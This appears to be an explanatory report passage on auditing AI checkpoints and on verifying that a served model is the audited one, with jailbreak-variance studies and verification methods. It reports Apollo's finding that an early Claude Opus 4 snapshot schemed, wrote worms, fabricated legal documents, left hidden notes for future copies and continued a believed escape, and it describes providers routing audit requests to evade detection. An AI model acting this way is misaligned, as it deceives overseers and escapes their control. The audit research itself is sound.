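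Both outliers were among the ten largest models. An auditor who drew one of those ten at random would have missed both 80% of the time. But they were the only runs whose training error suddenly jumped, so an auditor with access to the training logs would have known which runs to examine.

Runs with similar average scores still gave different answers to many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance in the same way as CAPA, to measure how far two runs agreed. Kappa stayed around 0.5 from fairly early in training until the end. If answers to four-option questions are spread evenly over the options, two runs with that kappa choose different answers to about three questions in eight. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds, though the researchers suspect this was due to unreliable bias tests rather than such large differences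 between the models.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in safety behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The researchers took models with 1 billion weights, pre-trained on 25 data recipes with three seeds per recipe. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

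A single model's average failure rate was typically 3 to 4 percentage points from the average for its recipe. That is more than the assumed 2 points, but the automated judge found that these models failed to refuse about half the prompts, and rates near 50% can vary more than rates near 5%. After checking the judge against human labels, the researchers put the true failure rate closer to 30%. About half of the variance between models came from the data recipe, a third from the pre-training run and a fifth from the post-training seed, although the intervals around these shares are wide.

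The models differed more clearly in which jailbreaks worked on them. Two models built on the same pre-training run failed on almost exactly the same prompts. Failures overlapped much less between models from separate runs on the same data, and changing the data as well made only a small further difference. The most effective attack template was the same in about two-thirds of pairs that shared a pre-training run, but in about a quarter of pairs from separate runs.

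An audit of one run can still be useful for another. The prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from a separate run only slightly less often. But if the hospital's developer blocked only the specific requests that produced harmful answers in the audit, the fix would work better for that pre-training run than for the next one.

Fixing the seed does little to make training runs more alike. Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice with its original seed and the same data. The resulting models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained from different seeds are. The researchers point to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations. A developer therefore can't recreate a lost checkpoint by repeating its training, which is another reason for the hospital's contract to require that the tested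 checkpoint be kept.

Fine-tuning adds more variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes models that became more harmful after further training on ordinary data. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of Qwen3-8B, a larger open model, under three training recipes. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by up to 2.3 points, and the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests differed by up to 8 points.

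A gap of 2.3 points between two values suggests a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (the gap divided by √2). But 2.3 was the largest of 35 gaps, so the typical spread was smaller, perhaps near 1 point. The 400 trials can be enough to pass the batch if the spread is below 1 point. The hospital's auditor would still need to measure the spread, because the Llama result shows that a different model and training set can produce a much larger gap.

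Some apparent differences between checkpoints come from variation between runs of the same test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that an unchanged model refused some prompts on one attempt and answered them on another. At a temperature of zero, this happened for 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model, and at a temperature of 1.0 for 12–24%. Part of the variation came from the judge. If an auditor asks two checkpoints each question only once, many of the disagreements may come from this variation, so the duplicate method runs the test twice on each checkpoint.

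### What small models say about frontier ones

These studies can't give a value of s for a frontier model. The largest model in the safety experiments has 8 billion weights, and even the largest OLMo 2 model is probably far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Noise fell with model size on several benchmarks but not all, so the results can't be reliably extrapolated to larger models. Chang and colleagues also left out the reinforcement-learning stages of the training recipe they followed, because those stages add no safety data. Frontier developers use reinforcement learning heavily, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came from changes to the reward signals used in that training.

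Some of the findings should still apply qualitatively. Models with similar average scores can fail in different ways, and a new pre-training run can change which attacks work. Candidates that a developer builds on one pre-training run share the part of training that most affected the pattern of failures in Chang and colleagues' experiment. An auditor therefore has better grounds for extending a result to another of these candidates with the same post-training recipe than to next year's model.

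Repeating a full pre-training run to measure the spread directly would take a great deal of compute. In an earlier seed study that Chang and colleagues cite, each run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Repeating only the post-training with several seeds takes much less. It would also measure the spread that matters for candidates that share both a pre-training run and a post-training recipe, but frontier developers often change the recipe between candidates.

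### Claude Opus 4 before and after repairs

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, includes Apollo Research's assessment of an early snapshot of the model. Apollo, an outside organisation, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of those in charge. It found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any frontier model it had previously studied. The snapshot had tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot internally or externally.

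Anthropic had seen similar behavior. It attributes most of Apollo's findings to a known fault in the early snapshot, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It doubts this was the sole cause, and says fixing the fault took several different changes to the training.

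The repairs changed some behaviours much more than others.

| Behaviour | Early snapshots | Final Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying system prompts for apps that deceive their users, such as one selling sham medical products | Almost every time | Back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models |
| Continuing a harmful answer that an attacker has already begun on the model's behalf | A serious weakness in one snapshot | Slightly worse than earlier models |
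| Goals stated when testers tried to draw them out | From silly to malicious | Typically harmless, with occasional odd exceptions |
| Continuing an escape from Anthropic's servers that the model believes is already under way | Ordinary training did little to discourage it | Still largely present |

The escape behaviour persisted because Anthropic added countermeasures only very late in training. An auditor with results for the early snapshot therefore couldn't have judged the final model accurately by applying one correction to all of them, because this problem remained while Anthropic had largely fixed others.

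Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model when it published the card. It argued from similar scenarios in its own automated audit that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* calls it a strange choice not to hire Apollo again for the final version, though it praises the card overall and criticises other companies more harshly.

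Apollo later compared the two versions, with Anthropic's permission. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released model schemed significantly less than the early one. This supports Anthropic's account, and it is better evidence than the system card had because the same outside group tested both versions. The comparison came after the release, so nobody deciding in May whether to use Opus 4 could have relied on it.

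Anthropic also reports in the system card that none of the snapshots it tested showed significant signs of "systematic deception" (quoted in Gruber, 2025). This is consistent with Apollo's result because Anthropic was looking for coherent hidden goals that the model would pursue across many situations, while Apollo measured how the model behaved after a prompt had pushed it towards a goal. A buyer comparing snapshots has to check that "deception" means the same thing in both results.

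### o3 and the dispute over earlier checkpoints

It can be hard to tell whether the model itself has changed, as with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with results from a preview version, then released it in April 2025. Scores on two well-known benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath, were much lower after the release. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

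| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath | Just over 25%, according to OpenAI | About 10%, according to the research group Epoch AI |

On ARC-AGI-1, the two o3 preview runs differed only in computing power. One used about 172 times as much as the other and scored 12 points higher. The released model scored at least 22 points below the lower-compute preview run, but more than computing power had changed. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the preview. The preview had also trained on part of the benchmark's public training set, and the released model had not. The preview result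 therefore didn't describe the product, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap came from the weights.

The FrontierMath comparison is even less conclusive. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. The set of problems had also changed, from 180 in OpenAI's test to 290 in Epoch's. To isolate the effect of the new weights, someone would have to run both models on the same problems with the same software and amount of computing power.

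In the same month, the Financial Times reported criticism of OpenAI for running safety tests on earlier checkpoints than the ones it released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. The o3 benchmark scores don't refute that, because the December preview may not have been the checkpoint OpenAI safety-tested in the spring.

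OpenAI's reply is still a factual claim that needs evidence. The differences may well have been small if the final training steps resembled the last steps of OLMo 2, but they could have been large if those steps included a repair like the one to Claude Opus 4. A developer that still has both checkpoints can find out by testing them side by side.

Outsiders still receive checkpoints whose descriptions don't make clear how they relate to the product. The February 2026 entry in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, describes its subject as "a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6". Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of that model.

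### Three of ten against six of ten

Small tests can make two checkpoints look more different than the evidence warrants. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported 6 of 10 for another checkpoint. With only 10 attempts per checkpoint, that difference could be due to chance.

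Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a gap if the checkpoints were equally good. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the checkpoints don't differ, those nine successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts, and the probability that exactly k of them belong to the first checkpoint is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k)/C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probability of three or fewer is about 0.185, and so is the probability of six or more. Together they give p ≈ 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, so these runs alone don't establish a difference.

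They don't establish that the checkpoints are the same either. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of about 60. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Long simulated attacks are expensive to run, so testers may be left with results that neither support nor rule out extending a finding to the next checkpoint. Other tests of the same two checkpoints could supply better evidence.

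### The highest score from several snapshots

A developer can avoid choosing between snapshots by testing several and reporting the highest score, as Anthropic did for some dangerous capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7. This score is cautious because it reflects the tested version that appeared most capable, but it isn't an estimate for the released model or for the average of the batch.

As with the variants on LMArena, the highest measured rate rises with the number of snapshots tested, even when the snapshots are identical. If the auditor runs 400 trials on each of five snapshots with a true rate of 5%, the highest measured rate will average about 6.3%. With 20 such snapshots, it will average about 7.0%. If the true rates vary around 5% with an s of 2 points, the highest of five will average about 7.7%. Two system cards are therefore hard to compare if one gives the maximum of three snapshots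 and the other the maximum of ten.

Here the bias makes the model look more dangerous, which is the safer mistake when the question is whether a capability has crossed a limit. If the released snapshot was among those tested and the highest score is well below the limit, the released snapshot also scored well below it. If it wasn't tested, it could be more capable than any of the snapshots that were.

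A list of maximum scores can also mislead, because the highest score in biology may come from one snapshot and the highest in hacking from another. The list may then describe a combination of abilities that no single model has. A developer could prevent these misunderstandings by publishing every snapshot's score next to the maximum and marking which snapshot it released.

### Whether checkpoints are random draws

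The formulas for a batch treat the tested checkpoints as random draws. Statisticians use a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the auditor has no reason to expect them in any particular order. Because seeds are random, ten runs with different seeds meet this condition well, unless the developer has left out the runs that went badly.

Checkpoints have an order, and training is supposed to make the later ones better. Near the end of a stable run, their order may hardly matter. Heineman and colleagues treat the scores of late checkpoints as independent and normally distributed when they work out how many to sample. This simplification is reasonable when scores fluctuate around a steady level, but it would be a poor description of Claude Opus 4 during its repairs.

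An auditor can look for a trend. Suppose five checkpoints, in training order, have harmful-answer rates of 9%, 8%, 6%, 5% and 4%. If the checkpoints were exchangeable, every order of these rates would be equally likely, and the chance of a steady fall would be 1 in 120. With such a trend, the average of 6.4% would be a poor summary because it describes an earlier stage of training. The auditor should report the trend and run most of the remaining trials on the last checkpoint. A steady fall doesn't guarantee that the rate will fall again after the next change.

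Test results can influence later checkpoints. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the results of its alignment tests affected the amount of harmlessness training and how strongly that training emphasised system prompts. The company also wrote a few dozen training prompts with a tool that it used in its audits. It considers that number too small to have affected the later tests, and found no appreciable change even in the behaviours that the prompts targeted. But a checkpoint that a developer has repaired in response to a test is not an independent sample from the same population as the checkpoint that failed it. If the repair was aimed too narrowly at the test, the new score will make the behaviour look better than it is.

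Sampling alone therefore can't justify applying an old result to a new version. Anthropic's pilot report extends its assessment of Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 by checking whether each claim behind the earlier assessment still holds. For instance, Opus 4.1 had become moderately better at working independently but had not improved on a test of covert sabotage, so Anthropic judged that its earlier methods for detecting dangerous goals were still adequate. The report supports some claims with new measurements like that one, but for others it states only that the release changes nothing. Such a statement is probably enough for a claim about protecting the weights from theft, which depends on the company's security, but a claim about how Opus 4.1 behaves needs tests of Opus 4.1.

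## Whether an outsider can check that the tested model is the one in use

The March snapshot may have passed its audit, but the hospital needs the provider to still be running it in September. Providers' public documents don't link tested snapshots to current services, so an outsider needs another way to check. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), Bluemke, Collins and colleagues expected customers to ask whether the predictions they receive come from the audited model.

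Outsiders can check this in four main ways, which need different amounts of help from the provider.

| Method | What the provider has to do | What a good result shows | Whom the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Calculate and publish a hash of its weights | The hash matches that of the tested weights | Whoever calculated the hash |
| Attestation | Run the model on secure hardware and pass on signed reports | The hardware loaded a particular program and weights | The chip maker and the authors of the protected software |
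| Cryptographic proof | Generate a proof for an answer | Particular weights produced this answer from this prompt | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| Statistical comparison | Nothing | The answers resemble those of a reference model | Whoever supplied the reference answers |

### A published hash

An auditor who has the weights can calculate their hash and publish it with the report. This takes very little computation, and nobody could later pass off a different file as the tested one. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a trusted registry of models, audits and findings, which would be a natural place for the hash.

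The hospital, however, receives answers and never sees the file that produced them. If the provider sends a matching hash in September, that doesn't show that the audited file produced the answers. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) warns that a dishonest provider can publish a fake hash. A provider could also copy the correct hash from the audit report.

An auditor with the deep access that higher Assurance Levels require could hash the weights on the serving machines, but would still have to check that customers' requests go to those machines. The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, filters, tools or routing. It is mainly useful for identifying what was tested, so that other methods have something to compare against.

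### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop even the machine's operator from tampering with a program running inside it. The chip measures the software loaded there and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer controls. If the report includes the hash of the weights, the hospital can compare that hash with the auditor's. The signed report connects the hash to a running program, which a published hash alone can't do.

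*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this method as fast, but points out that users have to trust the hardware vendor and the protected software. An attacker who found a flaw in the hardware or the software might be able to produce a valid report for the wrong model.

Attestation can also cover other parts of the served system, such as the system prompt and the output filter, if the provider runs them inside the protected area. A router outside that area could still send some requests to an ordinary server. To guard against this, the protected program would have to sign every answer, and the hospital would have to reject answers without a signature.

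### Cryptographic proof of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the hospital doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then generates a proof that the committed weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a design for such proofs in which the person checking the proof also compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. Without that step, a provider could give a valid proof for a model other than the one it announced.

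Proofs used to be far too slow for this check. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model with 7 billion weights.

Costs have since fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Renting the processor for the whole run costs 6.4 cents at public prices. The comparison with older systems is rough because the hardware and security levels differ. Part of the improvement comes from proving a whole sequence at once, whereas some older estimates assumed a separate proof for every new token. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, the company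 that developed Sable, but has published the code so others can repeat the measurements.

A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text, so a provider would probably prove only a sample of its answers. Sable has two further limits that matter for an audit:

- It proves a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For the 32-billion-weight model, this version's most likely next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. An auditor who tested the original would therefore have tested a different item, and should test the whole-number version instead.
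- Its proofs reveal some information about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a model's weights, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg, who is describing a competing system, says that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one processor for Llama 4 Maverick, but that by default each proof checks only one token, and that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes when sampling words.

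Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee to save computing time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only some of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof by an older system takes 388 seconds on the same model. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the provider commits to internal states and later answers a challenge about them, which adds about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model.

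Even a full proof leaves parts of the served system unchecked. The system prompt is part of the model's input, so the hospital has to know its text to check the proof. A proof about the model doesn't cover filters, search tools or other software that runs outside it.

### Comparing answers with Model Equality Testing

If the provider won't cooperate, an outsider can examine only the model's answers. Gao and colleagues developed Model Equality Testing for this situation. It checks whether an API's answers come from the same distribution as a reference model's.

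The auditor first collects reference samples. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages. They generated ten continuations of each extract from the reference weights and ten from the API, for 250 samples per source. Both used the same settings, including a temperature of 1.

The null hypothesis is that the API and the reference produce every possible continuation with the same probability. To test it, the auditor compares pairs of continuations of the same extract and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is

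distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the API − 2 × similarity between them

Suppose two reference continuations agree in 20% of positions on average, and so do two API continuations, but a reference continuation and an API continuation agree in only 18.5%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.185 = 0.03. If both sources were the same model, the distance would be close to zero, though rarely exactly zero because of chance.

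To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the auditor draws both sets of samples from the reference and calculates the distance, then repeats this many times. If the API's distance is larger than 95% of these distances, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. An API that matches the reference will fail about 5% of the time, which is the test's false-positive rate. An auditor who can't draw that many samples can instead shuffle the existing ones between the two groups.

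In simulations with models altered in known ways, such as by storing the weights at lower precision, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It detected most replacements by a different model every time, but detected a swap between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a small reduction in precision, from 32 bits to 16.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because 16-bit weights are common and widely accepted, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. They also lowered the false-positive rate to 1%. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all those of Together AI passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

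A failed test doesn't prove that a company used a different model. Lower precision, a hidden watermark or a wrongly set sampling parameter can also change the answers. Perplexity's continuations, for instance, seemed to vary less than the reference's. Still, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

The hospital's assistant has no published weights to compare with, but the auditor could collect reference answers from the tested snapshot in March and compare them with new answers in September. Gao and colleagues suggest the same approach for checking whether an API has changed.

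### When honest changes look like substitution

If the provider keeps the March weights but lowers the temperature, the distribution of answers changes, and a sufficiently large equality test will find a difference. If the contract promised only the same weights, an auditor who treated that difference as a breach would be accusing an honest provider.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for a signal that survives such changes. Their method is meant for checking relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. The auditor asks about obscure facts at the edge of what a model can recall, rightly or wrongly, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a silicon compound. The auditor keeps the questions that the official model answers consistently. Consistent wrong answers are useful too, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake.

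The auditor then asks the official model the questions again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answers changed on 4.3% of 681 questions. To allow for uncertainty, the method uses an upper confidence bound on this rate, which is about 6.4%. A relay claiming to sell Opus 4.6 fails if roughly 8% or more of its answers differ from the stored ones.

KBF detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a relay money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. When Fang and colleagues also varied the role prompt, the temperature and the use of retrieved documents, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 tests of genuine models, while Model Equality Testing raised 29. The temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and changing the temperature alone alters the distribution that Model Equality Testing compares.

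An audit of GPT-6 Astra with KBF costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready. On six real relay platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, and six of those seven were advertised as offering Claude models. Fang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take further evidence.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that KBF can wrongly reject an honest service when its settings change. The paper studies coding agents, where the provider controls many settings and may legitimately alter them. KBF rejected an honest service in 67.5% of audits when it ran Qwen3.5-27B with its settings for extended reasoning. Model Equality Testing rejected the same model in every audit with reasoning switched off.

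Collecting more data makes false accusations more common when an audit compares a service with a single reference configuration. Lu and colleagues found that honest services were falsely accused in 23.7% of such audits with one batch of tasks, and in 37.0% with four. The honest services do behave differently from the reference, and a larger sample is more likely to show it. Widening the tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because switching off reasoning can change behaviour more than replacing the model with a cheaper 4-bit copy.

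Their solution is to write the permitted configurations into the claim. The auditor collects reference data for the claimed model in each configuration and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. Suppose the contract permits the model to run with reasoning on or off. If an agent's behavior on its tasks fits only "on", while its answers to separate test questions fit only "off", the auditor rejects the claim, even though each piece of evidence would be acceptable alone.

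CertClaim kept false accusations within the permitted level across 18 combinations of models, agent software and tasks. Every older method exceeded that level in at least a third of the combinations it covered. CertClaim was weakest at detecting models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a closely related model, and it missed some of them.

Whether an alarm is false depends on what the contract promises. On the served-system view, switching reasoning off matters because the March result may no longer apply. An auditor should therefore list only configurations that the original audit covered. The same applies to numerical precision. KBF flagged none of nine providers that served lower-precision copies. That tolerance is useful for checking a model's name, but it would be a serious gap if the audit covered only the full-precision version.

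For closed models, both methods normally take their reference answers from the developer's own service. They can then show that a reseller offers something different, but not that the developer has changed the model for everyone, because the reference changes too. Stored answers can help detect such a change. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 models in September 2026 against answers from March, ten were still consistent, but GLM-5 disagreed with its earlier answers on 16.5% of questions, up from 4.2%.

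### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that randomly mixing the two models' answers makes the substitution harder to detect. If a random 1% of requests go to the cheaper model, 299 queries give a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, as in the search for defective checkpoints. But the answers aren't labelled by model, so the auditor still has to recognise which ones came from the cheaper model.

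Suppose 1% of requests go to the other model, and a test marks 60% of that model's answers as unusual but never marks a genuine one. The auditor then needs 498 queries for a 95% chance of at least one marked answer. A more realistic test will also mark some genuine answers. If it marks 5% of them, sending 1% of requests elsewhere raises the share of marked answers only from 5% to 5.55%, and distinguishing these two rates takes far more queries. The table assumes that the auditor knows the 5% rate exactly and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

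| Share of requests sent elsewhere | Queries for a 95% chance of meeting the other model | Queries for a 95% chance of raising the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | About 50 |
| 10% | 29 | About 250 |
| 1% | 299 | About 17,900 |

Most published tests have involved services that divert much more than 1% of requests to another model. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, KBF reached a 95% detection rate with one round of questions only when the diverted share reached 22% to 75%, depending on the models. A second round lowered this threshold to between 15% and 55%. KBF puts up to ten questions in each request, and the provider sends the whole request to one model, so an audit with 681 questions makes only about 70 independent draws. If 1% of requests were diverted, the audit would have about a 50% chance of reaching the other model. Using one batch of tasks, CertClaim detected between 71%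 and 100% of services that diverted about a quarter of their traffic.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for partial substitution, in which another model writes some of the answers. An honest change, such as a new temperature or system prompt, makes the whole set of answers more or less likely under the claimed model, whereas a substitute adds individual answers that stay unusual at any temperature. The method adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that remain unusual. It still needs a threshold that allows for unusual answers from the claimed model itself.

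The hospital may not need to detect a diverted share as small as 1%. If the main model gives harmful answers to 5% of risky requests, and 1% of those requests go to a model that always gives harmful answers, the overall rate rises only to 5.95%. To exceed the 8% limit, the provider would have to divert at least 3.2% of risky requests. With the imperfect test above, the auditor would need about 2,000 queries to detect that share reliably. A smaller share could still matter to someone worried about a single very dangerous answer.

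Cryptographic proofs would make the search much easier, because the auditor wouldn't have to judge whether an answer looked unusual. The hospital could choose 299 answers at random after receiving them and ask for a proof of each. At Solberg's price for long answers, this would cost about $19. If 1% of answers came from another model, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one answer the provider couldn't prove.

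All these calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like any others. A provider that recognises an audit can send every audit request to the genuine model. Lu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on ten leaked audits. It recognised at least 99.6% of further audits that used artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those whose tasks came from real software projects that also appeared in ordinary traffic. The hospital's auditor should therefore use realistic requests and send them through the hospital's own account at different times of day.

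### What "no difference found" can rule out

A test may find no difference only because it was too small. Its detection power is the probability that it detects a particular change if that change has happened. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider has replaced the model, and the auditor uses a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows how much a result of "no difference found" should lower the hospital's estimate.

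| Power against the suspected replacement | Remaining chance of a replacement |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 10% |

With a power of 5%, the test is as likely to raise an alarm about a genuine model as about a replacement, so the hospital learns nothing from it.

A test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a change, depends on the kind of change. Model Equality Testing nearly always detects a model from another family but often misses a small loss of precision, and KBF may easily detect a complete replacement but miss one that affects 1% of requests. The auditor therefore has to say which change the power refers to. A useful report might read: "We found no difference. Our test had a 95% chance of detecting whether the provider had switched 10% or more of requests to its smaller model. We did not measure its power against lower-precision copies."

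The auditor can measure power before the audit by running the test on known substitutes. To estimate power for partial substitution, the auditor can replace some of the genuine model's stored answers with another model's, then count how often the test detects a difference. If the auditor hasn't measured the test's power to detect a change that worries the hospital, the hospital shouldn't treat "no difference found" as evidence that the provider hasn't made that change.
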